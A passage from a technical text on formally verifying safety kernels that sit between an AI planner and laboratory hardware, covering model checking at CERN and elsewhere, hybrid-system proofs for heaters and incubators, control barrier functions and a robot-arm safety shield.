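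Simulation makes this problem worse because it lengthens the time between reading the sensors and moving the hardware. If a detailed simulation takes ten minutes, the rest of the laboratory can change in that time.

With the lock added, "close door" locks both the door and the arm before the kernel checks the command, and holds them until the door has closed. "Arm in" has to wait until then, when the kernel reads that the door is closed and refuses it. Only the two harmless orderings remain. No other command can change the door or the arm between the check and the movement, so the induction proof applies again.

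The lock has to cover everything the check depends on. "Close door" moves only the door, but its check depends on the arm. If each command locked only the device it moves, "close door" would lock the door and "arm in" would lock the arm, so neither would wait for the other and all four collisions would still be possible. *Safe-SDL* calls for exclusive access to "affected resources", which a programmer could interpret either way. Running both versions through a model checker would expose the mistake.

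Holding the lock until the movement ends also solves the slow door problem, since "arm in" cannot start while the door is still moving. But locks can cause deadlocks. If "close door" locks the door first and "arm in" locks the arm first, each may then wait forever for the device that the other has locked. Model checkers can search for deadlocks, and the usual fix is to make every command take its locks in the same order. "Stop pump" and "heater off" should not have to wait for a lock, because a delay could be dangerous.

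Safe-SDL's protocol releases the locks in its confirm phase, but it specifies only rollback and logging for an aborted operation. If the door jams halfway, the designer has to decide who may move the arm next.

### When there are too many states

Ten devices with eight states each have 8¹⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A program that examined a million combinations a second would need about 18 minutes to check them all. For twenty such devices, it would need more than 36,000 years. This growth is known as state explosion. Partly finished commands make it worse because the model also has to include the phase each one has reached.

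Symbolic search represents a whole set of states with one formula instead of listing them one by one. For example, "the door is closed" describes half of the bench's 16 combinations. The search then adds every state reachable in one more step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. Many tools store the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compact charts of yes-or-no questions that share their common parts. In the early 1990s, Jerry Burch and colleagues used these diagrams to check models with more than 10²⁰ states. The method works well when the formulas stay short, but for some systems the diagrams grow until the computer runs out of memory.

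Abstraction makes the model smaller by leaving out details that don't affect the rule. If a rule concerns only two of the ten devices, and the other eight cannot influence those two, the tool needs to examine only 64 combinations. A thermometer reading can shrink to "at most 80 °C" or "above 80 °C". To be safe, the simplified model must allow everything the full model allows. It usually allows more, so the tool may report a violation that cannot happen in the full model. Somebody then has to add back some detail to rule it out.

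Induction, as in the earlier proof for the bench, avoids exploring the reachable states. But it has to cover every state that satisfies the invariant, reachable or not, so it can fail for a rule that is true. On the bench, the pump never runs while the arm is inside, because the pump requires a closed door and the arm requires an open one. If a tool tries to prove this rule alone, it has to consider a state in which the door is open, the pump is on and the arm is outside. The bench can never reach that state, but the state satisfies the rule, and the kernel would then permit "arm in", which breaks the rule. The proof succeeds once the engineer adds the two door rules to the invariant. Some tools can find such additional conditions automatically.

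### A machine that carries radioactive targets

One of the machines most similar to the example bench is at SPES (Selective Production of Exotic Species), a nuclear research facility in Legnaro, Italy. A proton beam there strikes disks of uranium carbide to produce isotopes for physics and medicine. The unit that holds the disks wears out and becomes too radioactive for people to approach, so a remote-controlled vehicle replaces it. The vehicle has a trolley that moves the unit horizontally, a crane that raises and lowers it, an elevator that lifts a shielded box to receive it, and a gripper. If the machine got stuck partway, somebody would have to repair it in a strong radiation field.

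In *Formal Verification of the Control Software of a Radioactive Material Remote Handling System*, Lilli, Xavier and colleagues (2023) checked the procedure for removing a used unit. They first rewrote the control program as modules with explicit connections, because the original used global variables that made its behaviour hard to follow. A converter then translated the modules into input for NuSMV, an open-source symbolic model checker. The model also included a simplified version of the machine, in which each axis has a starting, an intermediate and a final state, and a movement can take any length of time.

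The team wrote six properties in temporal logic. Three require that the trolley, crane and elevator never enter their error states. Two concern collisions. The trolley must not move unless the crane is fully raised, and in particular it must not move while the crane is down and the shielded box is up. The last property allows the gripper to open only when the crane is down and the box is up, so that it cannot drop the unit from a height.

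Lilli and colleagues report only one error, which they planted themselves. The correct program moves the trolley back, then lowers the crane, then raises the box. In the altered version, all three movements start at once. Whether anything collides depends on which axis is faster, so an engineer could run many simulations without seeing a problem. In the model, a movement can take any length of time, so NuSMV also covered the runs in which the trolley is still moving when the crane and the box are in place. It returned a counterexample for the property about the trolley and the box. This is good evidence that the method catches timing errors that simulation can miss, though it doesn't show how many errors such programs usually contain.

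Allowing movements of any length makes the search require more computation. As the team introduced them one part of the machine at a time, the running time generally rose. For larger models, they suggest bounded model checking, which looks for violations within a fixed number of steps and then raises that number. It can find short counterexamples quickly, but finding none doesn't rule out a violation in a longer run.

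The check covered one procedure with a fixed sequence of movements. An AI planner would not follow a fixed sequence, so the formal model would have to allow any command at any time. This would add states, but most of the properties could stay the same.

### Access doors at particle accelerators

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has used model checking on safety programs for real installations. Its accelerators have access interlocks that keep people away from the beam. The beam, like the bench's pump, may run only while the doors are closed. The programs run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeatedly read their inputs, calculate, and set their outputs. A laboratory could also run its safety kernel on PLCs.

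*PLCverif* (2022) identifies two obstacles that had kept PLC engineers from using model checking: the mathematical models are hard to write, and many real programs have too many states. The paper describes a CERN tool of the same name that automatically translates a PLC program into a model, simplifies the model, and passes it to an existing model checker.

*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (Fernández, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2022) applies the tool to the personnel protection system of the Super Proton Synchrotron, a large accelerator at CERN. The accelerator has 16 access zones, each with a controller that runs the same program with different settings. The settings record which doors exist, which have an emergency handle, and which group of safety devices each door belongs to. The design document specifies 29 program modules with 106 formulas.

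One module decides whether a group of doors is in a safe state. Its inputs and settings have about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations, far too many to test. PLCverif checked 16 versions of the rule, one for each group, in 41 seconds, and all held.

The huge number of states is a poor measure of how hard the check was, because the module applies the same simple logic to every door and a symbolic tool can take advantage of that. The team ran into state explosion on other modules, which had many more inputs and settings.

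A different module controls the switch between running the beam and letting people in. PLCverif found several mismatches between this module's program and its specification, and Fernández and colleagues describe two of them. In one, the check took 93 seconds and the fault was in the design document, where a formula lacked a variable. In the other, the check took 147 seconds and the fault was in the program, which left out some of the conditions for releasing an access key. The engineers corrected the program before the system went into service. A counterexample shows only that the program and the specification disagree, so people who know the equipment have to work out which one is wrong.

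*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how CERN later verified a program for another laboratory, the GSI research centre in Darmstadt. The program keeps people away from the beam at FAIR, an accelerator facility at GSI. GSI engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and a separate CERN team verified it. They repeated the process until the program matched the requirements. As far as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues know, no organisation had previously entrusted another with verifying a complete safety-critical PLC program. An AI-run laboratory that employs chemists but no verification specialists might use a similar service.

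The GSI program contained ready-made Siemens functions whose code is hidden, so a model checker could not analyse them directly. One of them raises an error if a device's feedback signal fails to show the expected value within a set time, and keeps the error on until somebody acknowledges it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran this function in a simulator, recorded how its outputs changed, and wrote their own version in about 100 lines. They used PLCverif to confirm that their version reproduced every recorded case. The hidden function might behave differently from theirs in cases they didn't record, so the proof for the whole program rests partly on tests. This problem would be more common in a chemistry laboratory, where many instruments come with closed software and no simulator.

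### Adding clocks

The models so far have no measure of time, so they can express that the door closes after the arm leaves, but not that it closes within five seconds. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. The clocks all run at the same speed, and a transition can reset them to zero. Conditions on the clocks determine when a transition may or must happen. For the bench's slow door, a clock could start at zero when the door enters the "closing" state, and the door would have to reach "closed" when the clock reads between three and five seconds.

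Clocks can take infinitely many values, so a tool cannot try them one at a time. Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed in the 1990s that a tool can instead group clock values that allow the same future steps, and that there are only finitely many such groups. UPPAAL is a widely used tool of this kind.

A robot arm that shares a room with people is a good example. Suppose a scanner watches for anyone who approaches, and the arm stops when it detects someone. A person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards them at 0.5. The scanner needs 0.1 seconds to detect the person, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to brake evenly to a standstill. The distances are:

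- The person, over the full 0.5 seconds: 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m
- The arm before it starts to brake: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m
- The arm while braking, at half its original speed on average: 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 m

Together they come to 0.95 metres, so the scanner has to react while the person is at least that far away. A real installation needs more room to allow for an outstretched hand and measurement errors.

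In a timed automaton, a clock would start when the person comes within 0.95 metres, and the property would be that the arm has stopped by the time the clock reads 0.5 seconds. This property holds with the figures above. But suppose a kernel sits between the scanner and the arm and reads the scanner only once every 0.3 seconds, the cycle time of the access controllers at the Super Proton Synchrotron. The model checker covers every possible moment of crossing, including just after a reading, so it will show that the arm can take up to 0.8 seconds to stop. A few trials with a volunteer could easily miss this worst case. In the extra 0.3 seconds, the person and the arm approach each other by another 0.63 metres, which raises the necessary distance to 1.58 metres.

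The distances in this example come from ordinary arithmetic, and the automaton checks only the times. Its clocks run at a constant rate, so it cannot directly describe a reaction that speeds up as it gets hotter. Describing such a reaction requires differential equations.

### Adding chance

A model that allows sensors to fail and people to walk where they shouldn't at any moment will always contain an accident. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely that accident is. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker chooses an action in each state and chance determines the next state according to fixed probabilities. A tool such as PRISM can calculate the highest probability of an accident over all possible ways of choosing the actions. If the planner makes the choices, this is an upper limit on the probability of an accident under any planner.

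In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues used this method to design a safety controller as well as check it. They modelled a work cell at a British manufacturer, where a person and a robot arm exchange metal parts across a workbench and the arm takes each part to a spot welder. A light barrier detects a hand over the bench, and a laser scanner detects a person near the welder.

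The controller can respond to a hazard with one of four safety modes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people:

- The robot stands still, with its power on, while a person is in the shared space.
- The person guides the robot by hand.
- The robot adjusts its speed to its distance from the person.
- The robot limits its power and force, so that a collision does less harm.

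The controller can shut the cell down or signal the person to leave. The researchers described each hazard and the possible responses, and a program generated candidate controllers. The tools PRISM and evoChecker then searched for the candidates with the best balance of risk, output and nuisance to the operator.

The model includes assumed error rates. In the paper's example, the operator has a 10% chance of entering the cell knowing that the equipment is active, the scanner has a 5% chance of failing to detect this, and a missed hazard has a 20% chance of leading to an accident. Multiplying these gives one accident per thousand opportunities along that path. The model checker adds up the probabilities of all such paths.

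Averaged over the hazardous states, the modelled process had a 97% probability of avoiding an accident with a controller and 87% without one. This is a large improvement, but these averages don't give the cell's accident rate, because they count rare hazardous states as much as common ones. In the worst state, the probability was 63% with or without the controller.

The team also compared the controllers' scores for output and risk. Both scores are based on the engineers' estimates, so the ranking matters more than the exact values.

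| Response when the person reaches over the bench | Response when the person enters the cell | Output | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Shut down | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force | Shut down | 44.75 | 9 |
| Limit force | Adjust speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The controller in the third row produces 20% less than the process without a controller and 39% more than the one that always shuts down. The controller in the second row looks like the best compromise, since it gains about half of that extra output for a small part of the added risk. A laboratory could use such a comparison to decide which interruptions are worth the lost experiments.

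The models were small, with 322 states for one critical event and 21,670 for seven, and PRISM answered each query in under a minute.

Gleirscher and colleagues then translated a controller into program code, which passed all 100 randomised tests in a digital twin of the cell. They also tried a case that the model excluded, in which one person reaches over the bench while another walks up to the welder. The controller responded only to the person at the bench, and the welder stayed on. The model assumed a single operator, who has to leave the bench before entering the cell, so searching its states could not reveal that the assumption was wrong. Pandemic restrictions kept the team from testing the controller on the physical replica in Sheffield.

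### Estimating from random runs

Statistical model checking gives up the exhaustive search. It runs the model many times with random choices and counts how often the property holds. The number of runs depends on the precision that the engineer wants, and does not depend on the size of the model. Suppose the estimate should be within ε of the true probability, with at most a chance δ of being further off. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that this many runs are enough:

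n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, n is about 18,400. Some tools use methods that need fewer.

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) applies statistical model checking to robots that run on ROS 2, the successor to the message layer that ARChemist uses. Engineers describe each part of the robot's software as a state machine, and AS2FM translates them into a model for the checker. In the case study, an assembly robot carries a block that may fall from its gripper. The model has 14 state machines, and the property to be checked is that the robot starts a recovery routine within a set time if the move fails.

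The tool estimated that the property held with a probability of 0.499. The recorded runs showed that the robot checked whether the block had fallen only before it started to move, and in the model the block fell during half of the moves. When the program was changed to keep checking throughout the move, the estimate rose to 1. Each check took less than a second. A laboratory robot that carries vials could easily have the same fault.

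Even when the estimated probability is 1, the true probability could be as low as 0.99 with these settings. A laboratory that moves 100 vials a day might then drop one a day without recovering it. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases, but it can handle larger models than exhaustive checking can. In a comparison on a simulated grid, their tool was slower than an exhaustive one up to a grid size of about 110, but its running time grew linearly with grid size, while the exhaustive tool's grew exponentially.

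An AI planner also makes simulation difficult, because the tool picks each command at random and needs the probability that the planner will send it. Nobody knows these probabilities for a language model that reads new papers and results every day. An engineer can invent them, but the simulation's estimate then applies only to a planner that behaves that way. The exhaustive search of the bench's eight states doesn't need these probabilities, because it tries every command in every state.

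## Can a proof cover heat, reactions and motion?

A proof can cover heat, reactions and motion if equations describe them accurately, or at least give an upper bound on how fast they can change. Model checkers search a finite number of states or groups of clock values. But a vessel's temperature passes through infinitely many values and keeps changing between commands, so a proof about it has to work with the equations directly.

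A hybrid system combines discrete decisions with continuous physics. The heater on the example bench is a small hybrid system: every few seconds the kernel decides whether the power may be on. Between decisions, the temperatures follow differential equations, which give how fast each one is changing at any moment.

### Why cutting the power at 80 °C is too late

Suppose an electric element heats the liquid in the vessel. The liquid takes 2,000 joules to warm by one degree, and the element takes 200. The element draws 500 watts, the kernel checks both temperatures every 10 seconds, and the liquid must stay at or below 80 °C.

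If the rule is to cut the power when the liquid reaches 80 °C, the liquid will still get hotter than that, because the element has to be hotter than the liquid to heat it. If the element is at 120 °C when the power goes off, it holds 8,000 joules more than it would at 80 °C, and heat flows from it into the liquid until their temperatures match. If no heat escapes, both end up at 80 + 8,000/2,200 = 83.6 °C. If the liquid passes 80 °C just after a check, the heater can add almost 5,000 joules before the next one, which brings the final temperature to 85.9 °C.

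A sound rule has to count the heat in the element as well. Write L for the liquid's temperature and E for the element's. Their mean, weighted by heat capacity, is:

M = (2,000 L + 200 E) / 2,200

M is the temperature at which the element and the liquid would both settle if the power were off and no heat escaped. Heat flowing from the element to the liquid leaves M unchanged, and heat escaping to the room lowers it. Only the power supply raises M, by at most 5,000/2,200 = 2.27 degrees in 10 seconds. As long as the element is at least as hot as the liquid, the liquid cannot be hotter than M. The kernel can therefore allow another 10 seconds of power if M is at most 77.73 °C.

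With the liquid at 77 °C, the rule becomes:

(2,000 × 77 + 200 E + 5,000) / 2,200 ≤ 80, so E ≤ 85 °C

With the element at 120 °C, the kernel would refuse more power once the liquid had passed 73.5 °C.

The invariant is that M is at most 80 °C. A period without power cannot raise M, and a period with power starts at 77.73 °C or below and adds at most 2.27 degrees. The invariant therefore holds between the checks as well as at them. It depends on these assumptions:

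- The element is no cooler than the liquid at the start, and it gives off heat only to the liquid.
- The surroundings are cooler than the liquid.
- Nothing in the vessel reacts and gives off heat.
- Both sensors are exact, and the kernel reads them on time.

The calculation also uses a single temperature for all the liquid, so it fails if the stirrer stops and the liquid around the element gets hotter than the rest. Sensor error is easier to handle. If each reading may be off by one degree, the kernel can lower its threshold for M by one degree.

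### Writing the argument for a proof tool

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for statements about hybrid systems. To state the heater rule in dL, the engineer first needs the two differential equations. Let P be the power, S the temperature of the surroundings, k the heat that flows from element to liquid per second for each degree of difference, and m the same for liquid and surroundings. A prime marks a rate of change:

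200 E′ = P − k(E − L)

2,000 L′ = k(E − L) − m(L − S)

The safety claim is then:

assumptions → [( (?(M ≤ 77.72); P := 500 ∪ P := 0); t := 0; {E′ = …, L′ = …, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 10} )\*] L ≤ 80

The threshold is 77.72 rather than 77.73 because 77.73 was rounded up. The question mark marks a test that must succeed before the run can continue, := sets a value, and ∪ is a free choice between two options. Inside the curly brackets, time passes according to the equations for at most 10 seconds. The star repeats the whole cycle any number of times. The square brackets mean that the condition after them, L ≤ 80, holds after every possible run. The planner appears only as the free choice, so the claim covers any planner.

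KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL. A person guides the proof, and a small core program checks every step. The prover can use a differential invariant instead of solving the equations, which often have no convenient solution. A differential invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true because of the direction in which the equations make the system change. Adding the two heater equations gives 2,000 L′ + 200 E′ = P − m(L − S). With the power off and the surroundings cooler than the liquid, the right-hand side is never positive, so M cannot rise.

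### A verified controller for a real incubator

The bench heater is an easy case because switching it off is always safe. An incubator that keeps living cells near 37 °C has both a lower and an upper temperature limit, so neither "on" nor "off" is safe in every state. In *Safe Temperature Regulation*, Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues (2026) used KeYmaera X to prove the safety of a controller for this harder problem, then ran it on a real incubator. Their model uses the same two equations as the bench heater, but with air instead of liquid and letters instead of numbers, so the proof covers every heater that meets its assumptions, for an unlimited time.

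The air stops warming or cooling when the heat it receives equals the heat it loses. Setting L′ to zero shows that this happens at the temperature:

L\* = (kE + mS) / (k + m)

The highest and lowest temperatures the air reaches within the cycles are therefore values of L\*, and L\* depends only on the element and the surroundings. Isasa and colleagues used this to write an invariant with three parts:

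1. The air is between its lower limit, L_min, and its upper limit, L_max.
2. If the air is warming, L\* is at most L_max.
3. If the air is cooling, L\* is at least L_min.

They call this a directional invariant, because each limit matters only while the temperature is moving towards it.

The controller runs at least once every τ seconds. Before it turns the heater on, it has to be sure that L\* will stay below the upper limit until the next cycle. The element warms by at most Pτ/C in that time, where C is its heat capacity, so the controller may turn the heater on only if:

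E ≤ ((k + m) L_max − mS)/k − Pτ/C

A similar estimate of how far the element can cool gives the condition for turning the heater off:

E ≥ ((k + m) L_min − mS)/k × C/(C − kτ)

Both conditions compare the element's temperature with a fixed number. Neither uses the air temperature, although that is the quantity the controller protects. The team found that this made the proof much easier. It also let them rule out a deadlock at design time, because the controller always has at least one permitted choice if the heating threshold is at least as high as the cooling threshold.

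The proof exposed an assumption about the heater's power. The third part of the invariant relies on the element getting hotter as soon as the controller turns it on. With a weak heater, this can fail, because an element that is already hot may lose heat to the air faster than the current supplies it. The air could then fall below its lower limit with the heater on. The proof goes through if the power satisfies:

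P > m(L_max − S) + k(L_max − L_min)

The heater must be able to replace the heat that escapes at the upper limit, with some to spare. The incubator's heater supplied about 19 watts, well above the roughly 3 watts required with one of the team's parameter sets and a room at 21 °C. The proof also requires C to be greater than kτ, which means the controller must check often enough for the element's size.

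The team needed several rounds of design and proof. In principle, KeYmaera X can automatically prove any valid differential invariant, but large problems exceed its time limit. The team therefore divided each cycle into phases, according to whether the air was warming or cooling and whether the heater was on or off, and proved the four cases separately. They used the tool's counterexample search to find missing assumptions.

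For the experiments, they used an insulated box with a heater and a fan, and set the limits at 36.5 and 37.75 °C. The controller heated for as long as the rules allowed and then cooled for as long as they allowed, so it kept testing the thresholds. The team ran it with four sets of parameters:

| Parameters | Did the air stay within the limits? |
|---|---|
| First calibration | Yes |
| Second calibration | Yes |
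| Second calibration, with the air's heat capacity almost doubled | Yes |
| First calibration, with the heat loss coefficient m raised by 50% | No |

Both calibrations fitted the same measurements from the box, but their heating thresholds were about 8 degrees apart, at 49.5 and 57.6 °C. The heat capacity of the air appears in neither threshold, so it had no effect on safety. This is useful because people put objects of different sizes into an incubator.

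The failure in the last run doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof assumes correct parameters. A laboratory could make the same error without changing the software. If somebody moves an incubator next to an air vent, its true heat loss changes while the number in the controller stays the same. The plotted runs last about ten minutes each, so they are a useful check on the model but weak evidence about months of use.

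### Adding a reaction

The heater proofs assume that nothing in the vessel reacts. Suppose the full charge of the bench's reagent, reacting with no heat loss, would warm the vessel by 120 degrees. Let a be the fraction of the charge that is in the vessel and has not yet reacted. If the cooling fails at temperature T, the vessel can reach T + 120a. At 50 °C, the limit of 80 °C leaves room for a rise of 30 degrees, so a can be at most 30/120, or 25%. Chemical engineers use the same calculation to judge whether a process would survive a cooling failure.

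The reaction does not change this sum. When another 1% of the charge reacts, the temperature rises by 1.2 degrees and 120a falls by 1.2. The kernel therefore does not need the reaction rate, which is usually the hardest thing to model. Only heating and dosing raise the sum, and both need the kernel's permission.

With the element included, M + 120a must stay at or below 80 °C. (This treats the vessel's heat capacity as constant, although it grows as reagent goes in.) Suppose M is 50 °C and 22% of the charge is unreacted, which makes the sum 76.4 °C. Ten seconds of heating would raise it to 78.7 °C, and a dose of 2% would raise it to 78.8 °C. The kernel can permit either one but not both, because together they would raise the sum to 81.1 °C.

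The same inequality covers the example bench's delayed hazard, a build-up of reagent in a cold vessel. At 20 °C, up to half of the charge may be unreacted. But the kernel would then keep the heater off until some of the reagent had reacted, which might never happen in a cold vessel. The bench would be safe but unable to continue, and a person would have to dispose of the mixture.

The rule is reliable only if the figure of 120 degrees is accurate. If the hot mixture starts to decompose below 80 °C and gives off more heat, the sum is too low.

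### Correcting a command instead of refusing it

If a heater has adjustable power, the kernel can reduce the planner's command to the highest safe value instead of refusing it. Barrier functions provide a general way to do this.

Let x be the state of the equipment and h a function that is non-negative when the state is safe. For the heater without a reaction, h = 80 − M works. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the basic idea to a 1940s theorem by Mitio Nagumo. Under mild conditions, a system that starts in the safe region stays there if and only if h is not decreasing at the boundary, where h = 0. This condition shows whether a given system is safe, but it doesn't restrict a controller until the state reaches the boundary.

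A control barrier function extends the condition to the whole safe region. It lets h decrease, but more and more slowly as the boundary gets closer:

h′ ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition keeps the system safe because it prevents the product h(t)e^(γt) from falling below its starting value, h(0). The product's rate of change is (h′ + γh)e^(γt), which the condition keeps at zero or above. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

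To turn this into a rule for commands, suppose the equipment follows x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes what happens without it, and g describes its effect. By the chain rule, the condition becomes:

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x) u ≥ −γh(x)

The symbol ∇h stands for the rates at which h changes with each part of the state. At any given moment the state is fixed, so this is a linear inequality in u. The kernel then looks for the permitted command closest to the planner's:

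minimise ‖u − u_planner‖², subject to the inequality above

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem computers can solve quickly enough to repeat every control cycle. If the planner's command already satisfies the inequality, it goes through unchanged.

If the kernel ignores heat loss, which errs on the safe side, the condition for the heater is u ≤ 2,200γ(80 − M). With γ = 0.1 per second, this allows the full 500 watts while M is at most 77.73 °C, as the earlier rule did. At 79 °C, it cuts a request for 500 watts to 220 watts.

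*Safe-SDL* proposes the same quadratic program for AI-run laboratories. Here, f would contain the reaction speed and the reactor's heat loss, and u would include heating, cooling and the rate of reagent addition. An error in the reaction speed could then make the filter permit an unsafe command. A barrier function such as 80 − M − 120a avoids this problem because the reaction speed cancels out.

### Where the guarantee fails

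The obvious barrier function for the heater, 80 − L, where L is the liquid's temperature and 80 °C is the limit, gives the kernel no control authority. L′ depends on how much hotter the element is than the liquid, not on the power, so the barrier inequality contains no u for the kernel to adjust. With the liquid at 80 °C and the element at 120 °C, the inequality fails for every command. Ames and colleagues report that, for a closed and bounded safe region, if any controller can keep the system inside, then h satisfies the barrier condition, with a suitable increasing function in place of γh. The fault therefore lies in the choice of region, which includes states where the element holds too much heat for any controller to keep the liquid below 80 °C.

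One remedy is to use a function that includes the stored heat, such as 80 − M. Another is to apply the barrier condition twice, first to h and then to h′ + γh, which must also stay non-negative. With this second remedy, the guarantee holds only if h and h′ + γh are both non-negative at the start.

**Conflicting constraints.** With several rules, each command has to satisfy several inequalities at once, and sometimes no command can. Suppose an arm slides along a rail towards a wall. The motor controls the arm's acceleration, so the kernel has to apply the barrier condition twice. With a constant of 4 per second, the first application limits the speed to four times the remaining distance per second, which is 0.8 metres per second at 0.2 metres from the wall. The second requires an arm moving at exactly this limit to brake at 3.2 metres per second squared or more. If the arm carries an open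 vial that spills when it brakes harder than 1 metre per second squared, no command satisfies both rules, so the quadratic program has no solution.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts in systems with linear equations and linear safety rules. When every rule restricts the same command, each one sets a lower or an upper limit on it. A command that satisfies every rule exists if the highest lower limit is no greater than the lowest upper limit. An engineer can check this for a whole region of states before the system runs, and can use the same calculation to choose suitable constants for the last application of the condition.

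No such constant would help the arm, because the conflict arises in the first application. The designer has to reduce the constant used there from 4 to 1, so that the arm starts to slow down earlier. The arm may then move at no more than 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.2 metres from the wall, and it never has to brake hard enough to spill the vial.

The derivation assumes that the kernel applies the condition at every instant, but a real kernel reads its sensors at intervals. If the heater's designer chooses γ = 0.5 per second and keeps the 10-second checks, the formula allows up to 550 watts at M = 79.5 °C, so the heater runs at its full 500 watts. Ten seconds later, M is 81.8 °C, which is above the limit. With γ = 0.1 per second this cannot happen, because each second h loses at most a tenth of the value it had at the last check, so it cannot fall below zero before the next check ten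 seconds later.

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) gives corrected conditions for more general systems. In one of them, γ can be at most one divided by the time between checks. The kernel also has to add a safety margin in case h starts to fall faster before the next check. The margin is half the time between checks multiplied by the fastest rate at which h′ could fall. A larger margin rules out more harmless commands, so Breeden and colleagues tried to keep it small. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft turning, their conditions let the controller complete tasks that it could not complete with an older, more cautious condition.

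*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker guarantee that doesn't require such a margin. If the sampling error is small enough, the system stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe region. A laboratory could allow for this by setting the kernel's limit a little below the real one.

*Safe-SDL* acknowledges that barrier functions assume continuous control while laboratory commands are discrete, and it uses its transaction protocol to handle the mismatch. But the protocol's locks don't stop the temperature from rising between two readings, so the kernel still needs a limit on γ or a margin.

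**Model error.** If the element draws 600 watts instead of 500, ten seconds of power raise M by 2.73 degrees, and the earlier on-off rule lets it reach almost 80.5 °C. A designer who knows that the power is uncertain by 20% can calculate with 600 watts from the start, but can't allow for an error that nobody suspects. Ames and colleagues point out that the barrier condition also pushes a system back towards the safe region after noise or a modelling error has taken it outside. This helps when a vessel is half a degree too warm, but not when an arm has already hit a flask.

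**Unmeasured quantities.** The kernel needs a value for every quantity in the barrier function h. A thermometer in the liquid doesn't measure the heating element's temperature, and no simple sensor measures how much reagent has reacted. In the incubator study, both of the controller's conditions depend on the element's temperature, but the element had no thermometer. Isasa and colleagues estimated its temperature with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with measurements, in this case of the air. The filter used the same parameters as the controller, so the wrong heat loss coefficient in the last run distorted both the estimate and the thresholds. The team attributes the failure to this estimate. Some researchers train a neural network as the barrier function, but then the network also needs to be verified.

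### Robot arms and people

A proof about a robot arm often has to cover a person nearby, whose movements no equation predicts. Reachability analysis handles this by calculating every position that the person and the arm could reach within a short time. If a hand moves at no more than 1.6 metres per second, it will stay within 32 centimetres of its present position for the next 0.2 seconds. If that region doesn't overlap with the space the arm could occupy, the hand and the arm can't collide in that time.

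The exact regions are usually impossible to compute, so programs use simpler shapes that are certain to contain them. Shapes that are too large can make the arm slow down unnecessarily, but they can't cause the program to miss a collision.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a system of this kind called SARA shield. It sits between a planner and the arm's motors, and in each control cycle it goes through these steps:

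1. It calculates the next short movement towards the planner's goal.
2. It adds a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path.
3. It checks the movement and the braking against everything the person could do in that time.
4. If the check succeeds, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the most recent successful check.

The arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so the argument is again by induction and holds whatever goals the planner chooses.

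SARA shield permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is too low to cause injury, because a shield that prevented all contact would stop the arm whenever someone worked beside it. The energy limit depends on whether the arm could trap part of the body against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. When a sharp-edged tool touches a hand, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it is free to move away. With an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, which the team calculated for one of its tests, these limits correspond to speeds of about 10 and 42 centimetres per second.

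The shield therefore has to prove that trapping is impossible before it can use the higher limit. It can do this if the person cannot reach the surface, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface.

To measure how much the shield slows the arm down, the team recorded six people as they each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stopped robot. They then simulated the arm's movements with these recordings and calculated how much of its planned path it completed, compared with an arm that had no safety system. These are the results for a blunt tool:

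| Method | Share of the path completed | Proven safe under the team's assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No, because sharp tools can still injure |
| Stop at the last moment that prevents contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, with every contact treated as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

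With people working beside it, a real Schunk arm completed 93.7% of the path under SARA shield and 55.9% under the method that prevents all contact. More exact calculation greatly increased speed without giving up the proof. Laboratory staff have less reason to switch off a safety system that rarely interrupts them.

The team also let the arm collide with a force gauge that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tested four tool shapes on five body parts, five times each, and no collision exceeded its force limit. They entered the position of the body part by hand, so the results support the energy calculation but don't test the motion tracking.

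The guarantee holds only if the person moves at no more than 1.6 metres per second and doesn't actively push into a painful contact. The tracking system must also measure the body's position with a known maximum error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in their experiments, and a laboratory would need something comparable around every robot arm that shares space with staff.

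The energy limits protect people from the arm's impact but don't account for what it is carrying. A gentle bump that meets every limit can still spill a vial of acid on somebody's hand. For hazardous samples, a laboratory could go back to the rule that forbids all contact and accept that the arm will stop more often.

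## Can an experiment's program be proved safe before it runs?

By reading the whole program before an experiment runs, a checker can prove one kind of safety: that the program will never mix substances that a reference table lists as incompatible. The proof doesn't cover amounts or temperatures, and most newer checks on AI-written procedures are not proofs.

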